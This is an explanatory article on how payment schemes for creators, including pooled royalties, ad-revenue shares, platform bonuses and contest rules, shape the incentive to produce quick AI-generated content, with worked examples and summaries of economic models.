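# How pay per hour draws creators towards low-effort AI-generated content, and what this does to creative work

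## How creators are paid, and what counts as low effort

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video in response to an instruction, usually a written one. Since about 2022 it has been cheap and capable enough for ordinary people to use, and it has made many kinds of creative work faster. An illustration that used to take a working day can now take minutes. Creators (people who make pictures, text, music, video or games for an audience, paid or hoping for pay) mostly earn by the piece, the page or the view, and seldom by the hour. Someone who finishes pieces faster can therefore earn more in a week even if each piece earns less. How strongly this draws creators towards quick AI-generated work depends on how platforms, clients and contests pay them.

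### Effort, quality and the use of AI

Low-effort, AI-generated and low-quality content are different things, though arguments about AI and creative work often confuse them. Low-effort content is work that its maker spent little time on, whatever its quality and whether or not AI was involved. AI-generated content is work whose text, image, sound or video came mostly from a generative model. If the model played a smaller part, such as cleaning up a recording, the work is AI-assisted. Low-quality content is work that its audience, or a judge acting for that audience, thinks is poor. Quality has no single measure, so researchers use what is available, such as ratings, sales, views or a jury's scores.

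Low effort, the use of AI and poor quality can each occur without the others. A photographer who is in the right street at the right moment can take a striking news picture in a second, with no AI and almost no effort. A film-maker may spend two months generating a thousand clips with AI, discard nearly all of them and edit the rest into a short film that audiences admire. A novelist may work without AI for three years on a book that readers find dull.

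Quick work could pay very well even before generative AI. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying monthly bonuses to creators it invited to make reels, its short videos. Some found that simple clips using face filters, which add a visual effect to the face of the person filming, could go viral and earn them the programme's maximum bonus, which Fortune (2023) put at $35,000 a month. A great many people watched these clips, though views are a weak measure of quality.

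The insult "AI slop" covers all three ideas. Users of 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube were calling AI-generated pictures "slop" around 2022, when image generators became popular. The British programmer Simon Willison adopted the word on his blog in May 2024, newspapers followed, and Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025. Most people who say "AI slop" mean AI-generated content that looks careless and comes in bulk, though some apply it to any AI picture, good or bad. Nobody can tell from the word alone how long the maker worked.

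### Return per hour

Return per hour is the expected payment for a piece minus its money costs, all divided by the hours spent on it.

return per hour = (expected payment − money costs) ÷ hours

Suppose a creator can make two kinds of piece, neither of which has any expenses. One takes 10 hours and earns $200, or $20 an hour. The other takes 1 hour and earns $40. A creator who cares only about money will make the quick pieces, because a 40-hour week spent on them earns $1,600, while the same week spent on the slower ones earns $800.

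The weekly figure assumes that the fortieth quick piece earns as much as the first. If the audience tires, or there are only so many buyers, and the average payment falls below $20, careful work earns more again. Expected payment is also an average, and a lot of online work earns nothing while a few pieces earn a great deal. A clip with a 2 per cent chance of earning $2,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payment of $40, but a creator who makes such clips has to get by while most of them earn nothing. The formula leaves out anything that isn't part of the payment for that piece, such as enjoyment, or a reputation that helps sell the next one.

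A faster tool does not automatically favour careless work either. If AI let the careful creator finish the same $200 piece in 4 hours, it would pay $50 an hour, more than the quick one. Which kind of work pays better per hour depends on how far the payment drops when the hours drop, and that varies considerably between payment schemes.

### The main ways of paying creators

The oldest arrangement is payment for each sale. Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, lets anyone put an ebook or paperback on sale for free. Amazon's *Earn more with us* gives sample prices: a $2.99 ebook earns its author $1.79, which is 70 per cent of the price, minus a 30-cent delivery charge, and a $9.99 paperback earns $1.99 after printing. The author earns the same amount per copy whether the book took a year or an afternoon. An extra book brings in more money only if somebody buys it, but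 an author whose book fails loses little except the time spent on it. Buyers bear some of the cost of a weak book because they pay before they read it. Amazon bears almost none, because it prints each paperback to order.

When creators earn a share of advertising revenue for each view, advertisers supply the money and viewers give their attention. YouTube gives creators 55 per cent of the net revenue from advertisements on their ordinary videos and promises no minimum. Each extra video is another chance to earn views, and so money. A weak video takes hours of its maker's time and a few minutes of each viewer's, and the advertiser may have paid to appear beside something people regretted opening. Facebook has a similar scheme, which paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) explains that Meta pays more for posts that draw more engagement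 and has put greater weight on longer watch time since March 2026, but does not publish the weights. Creators on Facebook therefore cannot work out in advance how much more they would earn by spending another hour improving a post.

Pooled payment means that a company sets aside a sum and splits it among creators in proportion to pages read, streams or views. The best-known case in publishing is Kindle Unlimited, a reading subscription that Amazon renamed in October 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*. Under the rules in Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, authors divide a monthly fund according to the pages that subscribers read or listen to, and each page counts only the first time a given subscriber gets to it:

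author's pay = fund × (author's pages ÷ all pages)

Just Publishing Advice's *Kindle Unlimited Royalties Fall Even More For Authors* repeats Amazon's example of how royalties are calculated. If the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages in total, an author with 10,000 of those pages receives $1,000, or 10 cents a page. The real rate is far lower. Written Word Media, a book-marketing company, calculated about 0.43 cents a page in the United States for June 2025. At that rate, a 300-page book earned its author about $1.29 from a subscriber who finished it and about 9 cents from one who stopped after 20 pages.

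So pay per page penalises a dull book more than an outright sale does, because the author earns nothing more once a reader stops. Authors still have a reason to publish in volume, since a thousand readers who each give up after 20 pages bring in $86. Authors also don't know the rate when they write. The monthly rates listed by Written Word Media have ranged from roughly 0.40 to 0.58 cents a page since July 2015, and Amazon announces each month's fund only after the month has ended. The fund for October 2026 was $67.7 million, according to an Amazon notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The same fund now pays for listening, including to audiobooks narrated by a computer voice, so an author can earn from a second format without anyone recording it.

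Music streaming works on the same principle. Spotify has no fixed rate per stream. If an artist accounts for 1 per cent of the streams in a country, the label or distributor that holds the rights receives 1 per cent of the recording royalties there and pays the artist according to their contract. Spotify (2026) says it paid the music industry more than $11 billion for 2025. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* uses a simplified example to show why the rate varies. If $7 of a $10 subscription goes to rights holders, a subscriber who plays one track in the month generates $7 for that stream, while one who plays 700 generates a cent for each. In practice, Spotify pools the money from all subscribers. Since April 2024, a track has needed 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn any recording royalties, so a hundred tracks with 500 streams each would earn nothing from that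 pool.

YouTube also pools the money for Shorts, its short vertical videos. YouTube explains that a creator with 5 per cent of the eligible views in a country is allocated 5 per cent of the creator pool there and keeps 45 per cent of that allocation, or 2.25 per cent of the pool. From February 2027, YouTube will share this revenue only with channels that have drawn 10 million qualifying Shorts views in 90 days. A channel can reach that total with many little-watched clips or a few popular ones.

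In all these pools, an extra piece earns extra money if it attracts any reading, listening or viewing above the minimum. If the piece is weak, its maker loses the hours spent making it. The company loses little directly, because it pays out the same total either way. One creator's gain comes out of the other creators' shares, including the shares of those who never use AI.

Platform bonuses are payments that a company adds to attract or keep creators, often in return for a quota. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) guarantees $1,000 a month for three months to creators who have at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 a month to those with more than a million. Tubefilter (2026) reported that creators must post at least 15 reels in each 30-day period, on at least 10 different days, to receive the money. The $1,000 payment comes to about $67 a reel for a creator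 who posts only the required 15. Extra reels don't increase the guaranteed payment, though they may earn something through Facebook's ordinary scheme. The reels need not be exclusive to Facebook, and The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* reports that they may include AI-generated material if it is original to the creator.

A quota like this one rewards speed more directly than any other scheme here. Once a reel qualifies, the guaranteed money is the same whether it took ten minutes or ten hours to make, and Meta bears the cost of a weak reel because it has promised the payment in advance. Mainly the entry requirement discourages creators from posting low-effort reels, because people with 100,000 followers have an audience to lose. The programme is still growing. *Facebook expands Creator Fast Track program to Brazil* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports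 that Meta extended it to Brazil in November 2026, at much lower rates than in North America.

A bonus can also work more like a prize than a quota. Amazon's *KDP Select Bonus* describes a discretionary monthly payment, on top of the pool, for ebooks that "delight readers". The bonus for October 2026 was $3.4 million, about a twentieth of what Amazon paid Kindle+ authors that month.

A commission is a price that a client agrees for a particular piece before the creator makes it. An author may order a cover from an illustrator, or a company may pay a YouTube channel to feature its product (a "brand deal", which YouTube plans to encourage with incentives in 2027). Extra pieces earn nothing unless someone has ordered them. Finishing sooner raises the pay per hour on a fixed price and frees time for the next order, if there is one. Clients can send back work they can see is weak, or go elsewhere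 next time, so the creator bears much of the loss from it. The client bears the loss from weaknesses they can't see.

Contest prizes go to only a few entries. If 100 equally good entries compete for a single $1,000 prize, each has an expected payment of $10. A person who submits five entries against the same 99 rivals can expect about $48. Extra entries therefore raise a person's expected winnings if the rules allow them and each has a real chance, which quick entries may not have. Losing entrants aren't paid for their time, and judges spend time on every weak entry they read.

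### Content farms before generative AI

The incentive to make a lot of cheap material existed before generative AI. In the 2000s, companies known as content farms began to commission articles in bulk to match what people were searching for online, and sold advertising next to them. In 2009 Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, was working on a scale of a million items a month. A freelance writer might get $3.50 for an article, so earning $20 an hour meant finishing nearly six articles an hour, with about ten minutes to research and write each one. The site earned advertising money from every visit, whether or not the visitor learned anything.

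Content farms were good business for a while, and Yahoo bought one, Associated Content, for $90 million in 2010. The following year, Google changed its search ranking to push such pages down. After ChatGPT was released, content farms turned to language models, and some sites now publish hundreds of articles a day with very little human checking. Generative AI cut the time needed for an article from ten minutes to less than one. It also made pictures, songs and video far faster to produce than cheap labour ever had, so the same pay-per-hour calculation now applies to them.

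### Kinds of evidence

People have studied whether creators actually follow this arithmetic in several ways. Economic models calculate what a creator motivated by money would do, given assumptions about costs, pay and taste, so the results are only as good as those assumptions. In experiments, researchers randomly give some people an AI tool or a different pay rule and compare their work with everyone else's. Market studies use records from picture sites and bookshops, often with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that AI affected with the change in a group that it did not. Some of these studies rely on AI detectors, software that estimates how much of a work a machine produced, and these estimates can be too high or too low. Journalists have interviewed people who produce AI-generated content for a living and reported sums and working methods not found in any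 dataset, but only for a handful of people at a time. Platforms publish their own counts of uploads and payments, which outsiders can rarely check. Surveys reach many more creators than interviews do, but those with the strongest feelings about AI may be the most likely to answer. Freelance job records avoid that problem but cover only the work that passes through the sites that keep them.

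## What economic models predict

The simplest economic model of creative work has one creator, no rivals and a limited number of hours. Working out when this creator should stop improving a piece is enough to show how a faster tool can lead to less careful work, and when it doesn't.

### When to stop improving a piece

Suppose an illustrator needs an hour of setup for every picture, to find an idea, write the listing and upload the file. Each hour of work on the picture after that raises what it will earn, but later hours add less. The table uses invented figures to compare a picture made by hand with one that begins in an AI image generator. The generator does in one hour what takes the illustrator five, and the illustrator then improves the picture by hand at the usual pace.

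| Hours of work after setup | By hand: total pay | By hand: pay per hour, setup included | AI start: total pay | AI start: pay per hour, setup included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $5.00 | $125 | $62.50 |
| 2 | $30 | $10.00 | $150 | $50.00 |
| 3 | $60 | $15.00 | $170 | $42.50 |
| 4 | $95 | $19.00 | $185 | $37.00 |
| 5 | $125 | $20.83 | $195 | $32.50 |
| 6 | $150 | $21.43 | $200 | $28.57 |
| 7 | $170 | $21.25 | no further gain | |
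| 8 | $185 | $20.56 | | |
| 9 | $195 | $19.50 | | |
| 10 | $200 | $18.18 | | |

If the illustrator can sell only one picture, perhaps because a client has ordered one, the spare hours go to something else. Say that is a shop job at $14 an hour. The illustrator should keep working on the picture as long as the next hour adds more than $14 to its price, which gives the one-piece rule:

stop when the pay added by another hour = what that hour would earn elsewhere

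When the illustrator works by hand, the eighth hour adds $15 to the picture's value and the ninth would add $10, so the illustrator stops after eight hours with a picture worth $185. When the illustrator starts with AI, the fourth hour adds $15 and the fifth would add $10, so the illustrator stops after four hours, again with a picture worth $185. The client gets the same quality, and the illustrator saves four hours.

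Things change if the illustrator can sell any number of pictures at these prices. An hour spent polishing one picture is now an hour taken from the next, so the aim is to get the most pay per hour over the whole cycle of setup and work. This gives the many-piece rule:

stop when the pay added by another hour = total pay ÷ (setup time + working time)

The rule works because an extra hour raises the average if it adds more than the average so far, and lowers it if it adds less. For a picture made by hand, the average peaks at $21.43 after six hours, when the picture is worth $150. With the AI start, it peaks at $62.50 after one hour, when the picture is worth $125. In a 40-hour week, the illustrator can make 20 of these quick pictures and earn $2,500, or bring eight up to the $185 standard and earn $1,480.

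The same tool therefore doesn't change the quality of a single commissioned picture, but it lowers the quality of pictures made in series. With the AI, a second hour spent polishing adds $25 to a picture worth $125, as the sixth hour does by hand. That extra hour was worth working when the illustrator averaged about $21 an hour, but it isn't when starting another picture brings in $62.50 an hour.

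Biologists know the many-piece rule as the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. It describes when an animal that feeds in one patch of food after another should leave a patch that is running low. Travel between patches corresponds to setup. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) analyses what happens when the patches get better. If travel time stays the same, a small improvement makes the animal stay longer only if it raises the rate of gain at the old leaving point by a bigger percentage than it raises the total gained by then. An AI head start raises the total a great deal without raising the later gains, so the best stopping point comes sooner.

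A higher starting rate of pay alone doesn't produce this result. If the price of every picture doubled, both sides of the many-piece rule would double, and the illustrator would stop at the same moment as before. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* includes a version in which gains fade at a steady percentage rate. In that version, the best time to leave depends on how fast the gains fade and how long the travel takes, not on the initial rate of gain.

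A tool that speeds up every stage of the work after setup can make the pieces better. Suppose a picture could earn at most $200, with gains that fade steadily, so that five hours of handwork bring it to about 63 per cent of that value. If setup takes an hour, the many-piece rule has the illustrator stop after a further 2 hours 52 minutes, when the picture is worth $87. If AI makes the work after setup ten times faster but setup still takes an hour, the best stopping point is 45 minutes after setup, when the picture is worth $156. The illustrator earns more per hour by doing more to each picture, because starting another one still takes a full hour.

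The prediction of careless work therefore holds only if AI speeds up the beginning of a piece much more than the end. A researcher quoted in the HKU Bulletin (2026), the University of Hong Kong's research magazine, describes this pattern, in which "good enough" results come very quickly but further improvement takes a lot of labour. Longer setup favours spending more time on each piece. If each picture in the table needed five hours of setup, the illustrator would work for eight hours by hand, or two with the AI start.

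Most creators are somewhere between the two cases. Someone who works on commission, one order at a time, is close to the one-piece case. An author paid per page read, or a channel owner paid per view, is closer to the many-piece case until the audience loses interest and each new piece earns less than the last.

### When everybody speeds up

Unlike the illustrator's prices, a creator's pay in a pooled payment scheme depends on what other creators do, because they are all paid from the same sum.

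Suppose ten creators share $1,000 in proportion to the attention their work attracts. Each spends 10 hours on one handmade piece, all ten pieces attract the same attention, and each creator earns $100. One of them then spends the 10 hours on ten AI-generated pieces instead. Each of these attracts 40% as much attention as a handmade piece, so together they attract four times as much. Total attention rises from the equivalent of 10 handmade pieces to 13, so this creator earns 4/13 of the money, about $308, and each of the others earns 1/13, about $77. The $208 gain comes entirely out of the other nine creators' pay.

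The other nine have the same incentive to switch, because someone who switches always earns four times as much as someone who doesn't, however many have already switched.

| Creators who have switched | Pay of each who switched | Pay of each who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100 |
| 1 | $308 | $77 |
| 5 | $160 | $40 |
| 9 | $108 | $27 |
| 10 | $100 | – |

Once all ten have switched, each earns $100 for 10 hours, as at the start. There are now 100 pieces instead of ten, and each piece earns $10 instead of $100. If the AI tool costs $20 a month, everyone is $20 worse off than before the switch. No creator can fix this alone, since one who went back to handwork would earn $27. An agreement to stay with handwork would also be fragile, because the first person to break it would triple their pay.

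All this assumes that the pool stays at $1,000. The result is different if new pieces bring in new viewers, who bring in more money. If the pool grows in proportion to the attention that the pieces attract, a lone switcher earns $400, the others keep their $100, and everyone earns $400 once all have switched. In a middle case, the pool only doubles when attention quadruples. A lone switcher then earns about $351 and the others about $88 each, and each creator earns $200 if all ten switch. Creators as a group gain in this case, but those who don't switch still earn less than before.

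The audience can also shrink. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a platform where human creators compete with the platform's own AI, and visitors divide their attention in proportion to quality. They assume that people come for the human-made work, so the number of visitors depends only on its total quality:

visitors = a constant × (total quality of human-made work)^γ

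The parameter γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how strongly visitors respond to human quality. At 0 the audience is fixed, and at 1 its size is proportional to human quality.

That model concerns a platform's AI, but the same assumption can be added to the example of the ten creators. With γ at 0.5, each of the first nine creators to switch raises their own pay by doing so, but the pool falls from $1,000 to about $316. The nine end up with $34 each, compared with $100 at the start, while the one creator still working by hand gets about $9. That creator still has no reason to switch, because without any human-made work there would be no visitors and no money.

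The theory and simulations in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, suggest that human and AI-generated content can settle into a stable mix. The paper uses a generalised Tullock contest, a standard model in which rivals split a prize in proportion to what they put in.

### Poor AI, good AI and labels

The ten creators in the example were all already in the market, but generative AI also brings in people who couldn't previously make anything worth showing. Tianxin Zou of the University of Florida, Zijun Shi of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Yue Wu of the University of Pittsburgh modelled such a market in the Journal of Marketing Research. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators*, they let novices enter with AI tools and then raised the tools' quality from poor to expert level.

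While the AI work is middling, both consumers and professional creators lose. The novices add so much material that it "congests the recommendation systems", in Zou's words, and people have more trouble finding the professionals' work. As a simple illustration, suppose a feed picks at random from 100 professional and 100 amateur videos, and a viewer stops after five. The chance of seeing no professional video is about 3 per cent. If novices add 800 AI-generated videos, it rises to 59 per cent, even though the number and quality of professional videos haven't changed. Real recommendation systems choose far better than at random, so the true effect is smaller, by an amount that depends on how quickly they identify good new uploads.

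As AI quality rises, consumers lose less when the feed shows them a novice's video. If the quality is high enough, consumers, novices and professionals can all be better off. Professionals gain by using AI to improve work that was already good. Zou advises them to learn to do this and to check whether their audience likes the result.

The congestion is a reason to label content. Zou argues that it would go away if consumers could see which content came from professionals, because they could go straight to it. In the feed of 1,000 videos, a viewer who filtered out 800 correctly labelled AI videos would again see professional work half the time.

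That argument works best while professionals mostly avoid AI. If they follow Zou's advice and use it, their work will carry the same "AI" label as novices' work, and viewers who filter out labelled work will miss both. The label also has to be accurate, and novices who expect viewers to avoid labelled work have a reason to leave it off. Other economists have modelled when creators would disclose AI use truthfully and how platforms might respond through what they pay creators.

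### Working less because others' work helps

AI can also reduce creators' effort by letting them benefit from one another's work. Language models learn from what people have put online, or look it up while answering, so one writer's careful research can improve another writer's AI-assisted article. Economists call this a spillover. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how spillovers affect creators who compete for attention.

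In their model, each creator chooses how much effort to make, from none to the most they can manage, and bears the cost. The quality of each creator's work depends on their own effort and on everyone else's. The platform can see the quality but not the effort, and it divides a fixed amount of attention according to quality. Ohayon and colleagues also assume that other people's effort never makes one's own effort less productive, and may make it more so. One of their formulas, simplified here to two equally able creators, is:

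quality = own effort × (1 + the other creator's effort)

Suppose these two share $1,000 a week in proportion to quality, can each work up to 40 hours and value their time at $10 an hour. Effort is the fraction of the 40 hours that each works. Without spillovers, each creator's quality would equal their own effort, and each would settle on 25 hours. Another hour would then bring in about $10 more, the value they place on it. With spillovers, each settles on about 17.4 hours, because an extra hour also improves the rival's work and so brings in less of the shared money.

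Effort has fallen by 30 per cent, but quality is unchanged in this simple case, because the help each creator gets from the other exactly makes up for the lost hours. Both creators are better off, but the audience gets worse work than it could have. If both creators worked the full 40 hours, each piece would be 3.2 times as good by the formula's measure, but splitting the money in proportion to quality gives neither of them a reason to do so.

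Creators' effort levels may also never settle. Ohayon and colleagues show that two common ways of dividing attention, the proportional split and giving everything to the best piece, are unstable, meaning that for some groups of creators there is no set of effort levels that everyone would be content to keep. A winner-takes-all contest, for example, could go round in circles: two equal rivals keep outdoing each other until the prize is no longer worth the effort, one gives up, the other relaxes, and the first comes back.

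One proposal is for the platform to reserve a maximum share of attention for each creator in advance and allocate it according to that creator's own quality. A rival's good work then can't reduce what a creator receives, and it may help. In the two-person example, each creator has $500 reserved and gets all of it only for work of the highest possible quality. If one works 40 hours, the other earns $12.50 for each hour worked, which is more than the $10 it costs, so both work the full week.

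This payment rule has drawbacks. If one creator does nothing, an hour of the other's time earns only $6.25, so it is also stable for both to do nothing. Ohayon and colleagues prove that whenever the rule has several stable outcomes, one of them is best for every creator and has the highest total quality, and that creators can reach it by repeatedly adjusting to each other. But creators can still be better off under a different rule. In the example, each creator gains $100 a week after the cost of their time, compared with $326 under the proportional split, so creators might well oppose the change.

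Attention that creators don't earn goes to other material, which may include AI-generated filler. To set good shares, the platform also has to know whose work helps whom. Even then, finding the best shares is computationally very hard in general. Ohayon and colleagues offer faster methods that come close to the best shares in certain cases, such as large groups with random links between creators.

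### More attempts, more hits

So far, more pieces have mostly meant more competition. But people are bad at predicting which creative works will succeed, so making more of them can also be a way to find the good ones. If each song has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a hit, 100 songs have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one hit, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance.

Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel developed this idea for an earlier fall in costs, when digital recording and distribution made music much cheaper to release. The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. In their model, from *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), a record label releases a song if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. When the cost falls, labels release songs they would previously have turned down.

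If labels could predict a song's popularity perfectly, all the extra songs would be less popular than the ones already on sale, and listeners would gain little. If labels often guess wrong, some of the songs they would have rejected turn out to be hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel compare releasing more songs to taking more draws from an urn.

To measure the difference, they estimated demand from digital track sales in 17 countries in 2011. They also forecast each new American song's appeal from facts such as the artist's past sales and the record label, but their main forecast explained only about a third of the variation. They then calculated how much listeners would lose if two thirds of that year's new songs were removed from the American market.

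Aguiar and Waldfogel measured consumer surplus, the value buyers get from goods beyond what they pay. Removing the songs with the lowest forecasts reduced it by about $10.1 million, while removing the songs that actually proved least popular reduced it by about $0.5 million. So unpredictability made the extra songs nearly 20 times as valuable to listeners. Both sums are small compared with American music sales of $7 billion that year, partly because more than two million other songs stayed on sale. Aguiar and Waldfogel trust the ratio more than the dollar amounts.

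Working quickly can make sense for creators who can't tell which of their ideas will catch on. They may do better to release rough versions of ten ideas and polish the one people like than to spend the same hours perfecting one that nobody wants. But this depends on quick pieces having a real chance of being good, and AI may change that chance as well as the number of attempts.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, compare books at a given place in the ranking, such as the hundredth-best of the month. This shows whether readers have more good books to choose from, even when the average gets worse. For example, suppose 1,000 books come out in a month, and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of the spread) of 10. The hundredth-best book then scores about 63. If AI raises the number of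 books to 5,000 and lowers the average to 45, but the spread stays the same, the hundredth-best scores about 66, so readers who stick to the top hundred are slightly better off.

The result depends on the assumed figures. If the average fell to 40, the hundredth-best book would score about 61, which is worse than before. If the average were 45 but AI made the books more alike and halved the spread, the hundredth-best book would score only about 55, because five thousand competent and similar books would include very few outstanding ones. A later version of the same paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), estimates that AI books have raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

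Cheap work can be useful without being outstanding. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) points out that much niche content never gets made because its audience is too small to cover the cost. For example, a song about a village football club might be worth $1 each to 200 people. Nobody would spend $500 of working time on it, but someone might spend $20, and the listeners would benefit even if every critic found the song dull.

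### What the models assume about demand and quality

The pessimistic and optimistic models' predictions differ partly because their assumptions about the audience differ. Ohayon and colleagues hold total attention fixed, so creators can only take it from one another, and they leave a changing audience to future work. Aguiar and Waldfogel let people choose not to buy a song, so an appealing new song can add to total sales as well as take sales from other songs.

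They also assume that listeners can find the good songs among the new ones, which listeners fail to do in the University of Florida model. They had some evidence for this assumption in music, where artists on independent labels and new artists made up a growing share of the best-sellers even as releases multiplied. But releases only tripled over eight years, and almost every extra song still took somebody time to write and record.

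Audiences may also change how carefully they choose. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), audiences decide whether to put effort into picking out good content, and creators decide whether to make it. High quality can last if picking is easy enough and good work is rewarded enough. If picking becomes too hard, audiences stop trying, creators lose their reward for good work, and the market can collapse into low-quality content. Showing people more content doesn't necessarily help. Generative AI could push a market towards this collapse by making good and bad work harder to tell apart.

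The models' predictions depend just as much on their assumptions about quality. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) assumes that AI can easily replace skilled people in low-quality content but mostly has to work alongside them in high-quality content. Cheaper AI therefore cuts the cost of poor work more than the cost of good work, and the model's prediction of a flood of poor content depends on this difference. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) sets the quality of a human-made piece at 1 and assumes that an AI-generated piece costs a fraction as much and may be better or worse.

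The example of the ten creators also depends on a number of this kind. In it, an AI-generated piece attracts 0.4 times as much attention as a handmade one. Since a creator who switches makes ten pieces for every one made by hand, switching pays whenever that ratio is above 0.1. If it were 0.08, the first creator to switch would earn about $82 instead of $100, and would do better to return to working by hand.

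## How contest rules change the return on effort

Contests don't pay for the hours spent on an entry, and they usually pay nothing for an entry that loses. A contestant's hourly earnings therefore depend on the contest weighting, the rule that sets a score or a share of the prize based on judged quality, votes, the number of entries or the use of AI. Organisers write that rule, so they can decide whether quick AI entries pay better than careful ones.

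### Rank-order and Tullock contests

Economists mostly describe contests with one of two models. In a rank-order contest, judges put the entries in order and the prizes go to those at the top. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of what everyone has put in, which may be hours, money or votes:

chance of winning = own effort ÷ total effort

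In a raffle, someone who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Pooled payment follows the same formula, except that each creator gets a guaranteed share of the money instead of a chance to win all of it.

Low-effort entries do far better in a Tullock contest than in a rank-order contest. For example, one contestant might spend 10 hours on a single entry while a rival spends the same time generating 20 entries with AI, each half as strong. In a Tullock contest, the 20 entries together count as much as 10 careful ones, so the rival wins 10 times out of 11. In a rank-order contest with judges who never make mistakes, the rival always loses, because each of the 20 entries is worse than the careful one.

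Real AI entries vary in quality, though, so quantity has some value even in a rank-order contest. Suppose the careful entry will score 80, and AI entries average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A single AI entry has about a 2 per cent chance of beating 80, but the best of 20 has a 37 per cent chance. If the standard deviation is only 5, the chance that any of the 20 beats 80 is less than 0.1 per cent. Submitting many quick entries is therefore a much better bet when their quality varies widely than when they are consistently mediocre.

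When entries take less time to make, judges also have more work. Suppose ten equally good contestants compete for $1,000 in a Tullock contest and value their time at $20 an hour. In the standard solution, each spends $90 worth of time, or four and a half hours. If an entry takes 45 minutes, each contestant submits six and the judges look at 60. If AI cuts the time to four and a half minutes, each contestant still spends four and a half hours and still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but submits 60 entries, so the judges look at 600.

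The two models can also describe the same contest. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied an online platform where a client asks for a logo, freelance designers submit as many as they like, and the client pays for one. This looks like a rank-order contest, but if the client's choice depends partly on luck that follows a certain standard distribution, each designer's chance of winning is also a Tullock share, with the quality of the designs in place of effort.

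Clients on this platform rate designs from one to five stars while the contest is running, so Gross could estimate how many lower-rated designs it takes to match a higher-rated one. One five-star design adds as much to a designer's chance of winning as a dozen with four stars, 137 with three or almost 2,000 with one. If a five-star logo takes 10 hours, making four-star logos is a better use of the time only if each takes less than 50 minutes. A three-star logo would have to take less than four and a half minutes, and a one-star logo less than 18 seconds. Half an hour per logo would therefore be fast enough for an AI tool that makes four-star logos, but far too slow for one that makes three-star logos. The ratings predate image generators, and few clients would look through 137 similar logos from one person, so these figures are only a rough guide to contests today.

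### Giving AI entries less weight

An organiser who wants to accept AI entries without letting them take most of the prize money could multiply their votes by a weight below 1. Suppose a contest shares out its prize money in proportion to votes, and each vote turns out to be worth $1. A human entry takes 10 hours and draws 100 votes, while an AI entry takes half an hour and draws 50 votes before weighting.

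| Weight on AI votes | Pay for one AI entry | AI pay per hour | Human pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reduction) | $50 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $50 | $10 |
| 0.1 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.05 | $2.50 | $5 | $10 |

A half weight sounds severe, but it leaves the AI entry paying five times as much per hour. The weight has to fall below 0.1 before the human entry pays better, because the AI entry draws half the votes in a twentieth of the time. In general, AI entries pay less per hour if:

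weight < (AI hours ÷ human hours) ÷ (AI votes ÷ human votes)

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. The value of a vote doesn't affect this result. With a fixed prize fund, each vote would be worth less as more entries came in, but pay for both kinds of entry would fall by the same percentage.

The right weight changes as the tools change. If AI entries improved enough to draw as many votes as human ones, the limit would drop to 0.05, and if they also took only 15 minutes, it would drop to 0.025. An organiser who sets the weight at 0.09 this year could find that quick entries pay best again next year.

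A single weight also hits careful users of AI hardest, because it puts off people who spend a week on an entry long before it puts off people who spend half an hour. A film-maker who spends 40 hours on an AI-generated film that draws 200 votes earns $5 an hour with no reduction. With a weight of 0.1, that falls to 50 cents an hour, while someone making half-hour entries still gets $10.

The closest thing to a weight in an actual contest is an instruction to judges. *Policy on Use of A.I*, the 2026 policy of a student art contest, rejects art made wholly by AI but lets students use AI in their work. Students must explain how they used it, state what portion of the piece it generated and supply their prompts. The contest tells judges to "account for any use of A.I." but doesn't specify by how much, so students can't work out beforehand how much using AI will lower their score.

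Other organisers reward the use of AI. Under TCCP's *GENERATE 2025 Scoring Rubric*, for an AI art contest, judges consider whether entrants have explained their creative process and named their tools, and may disqualify an entry made without AI. DKG's *AI (Artificial Intelligence) Art Rubric* (2025) requires at least two prompts for top marks in one criterion. Writing two prompts can take less than a minute, so this requirement does little to make entrants work longer.

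### Entry caps, fees and separate categories

A cap on entries also reduces the advantage of quick work. In the unweighted voting example, someone who spent 10 hours on AI entries could submit 20 and earn $1,000, if each drew as many votes as the first. With a limit of one entry per person, they earn $50 and have nine and a half hours left over. A careful entry earns $100, so it is the better choice if those spare hours are worth less than $5.26 each. Anyone with ordinary paid work or another contest to enter will still prefer the quick entry. Combining the cap with a half weight raises the threshold to $7.89 an hour.

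A cap also has to be low enough to matter. In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik asked online workers for ideas for attention checks, which are questions that test whether people are reading a survey properly. Each worker could submit up to 35 ideas in a week. Nobody reached the limit, though one person submitted 26. Each idea took about 11 minutes on average, but the same limit might restrict someone who could generate an idea in seconds.

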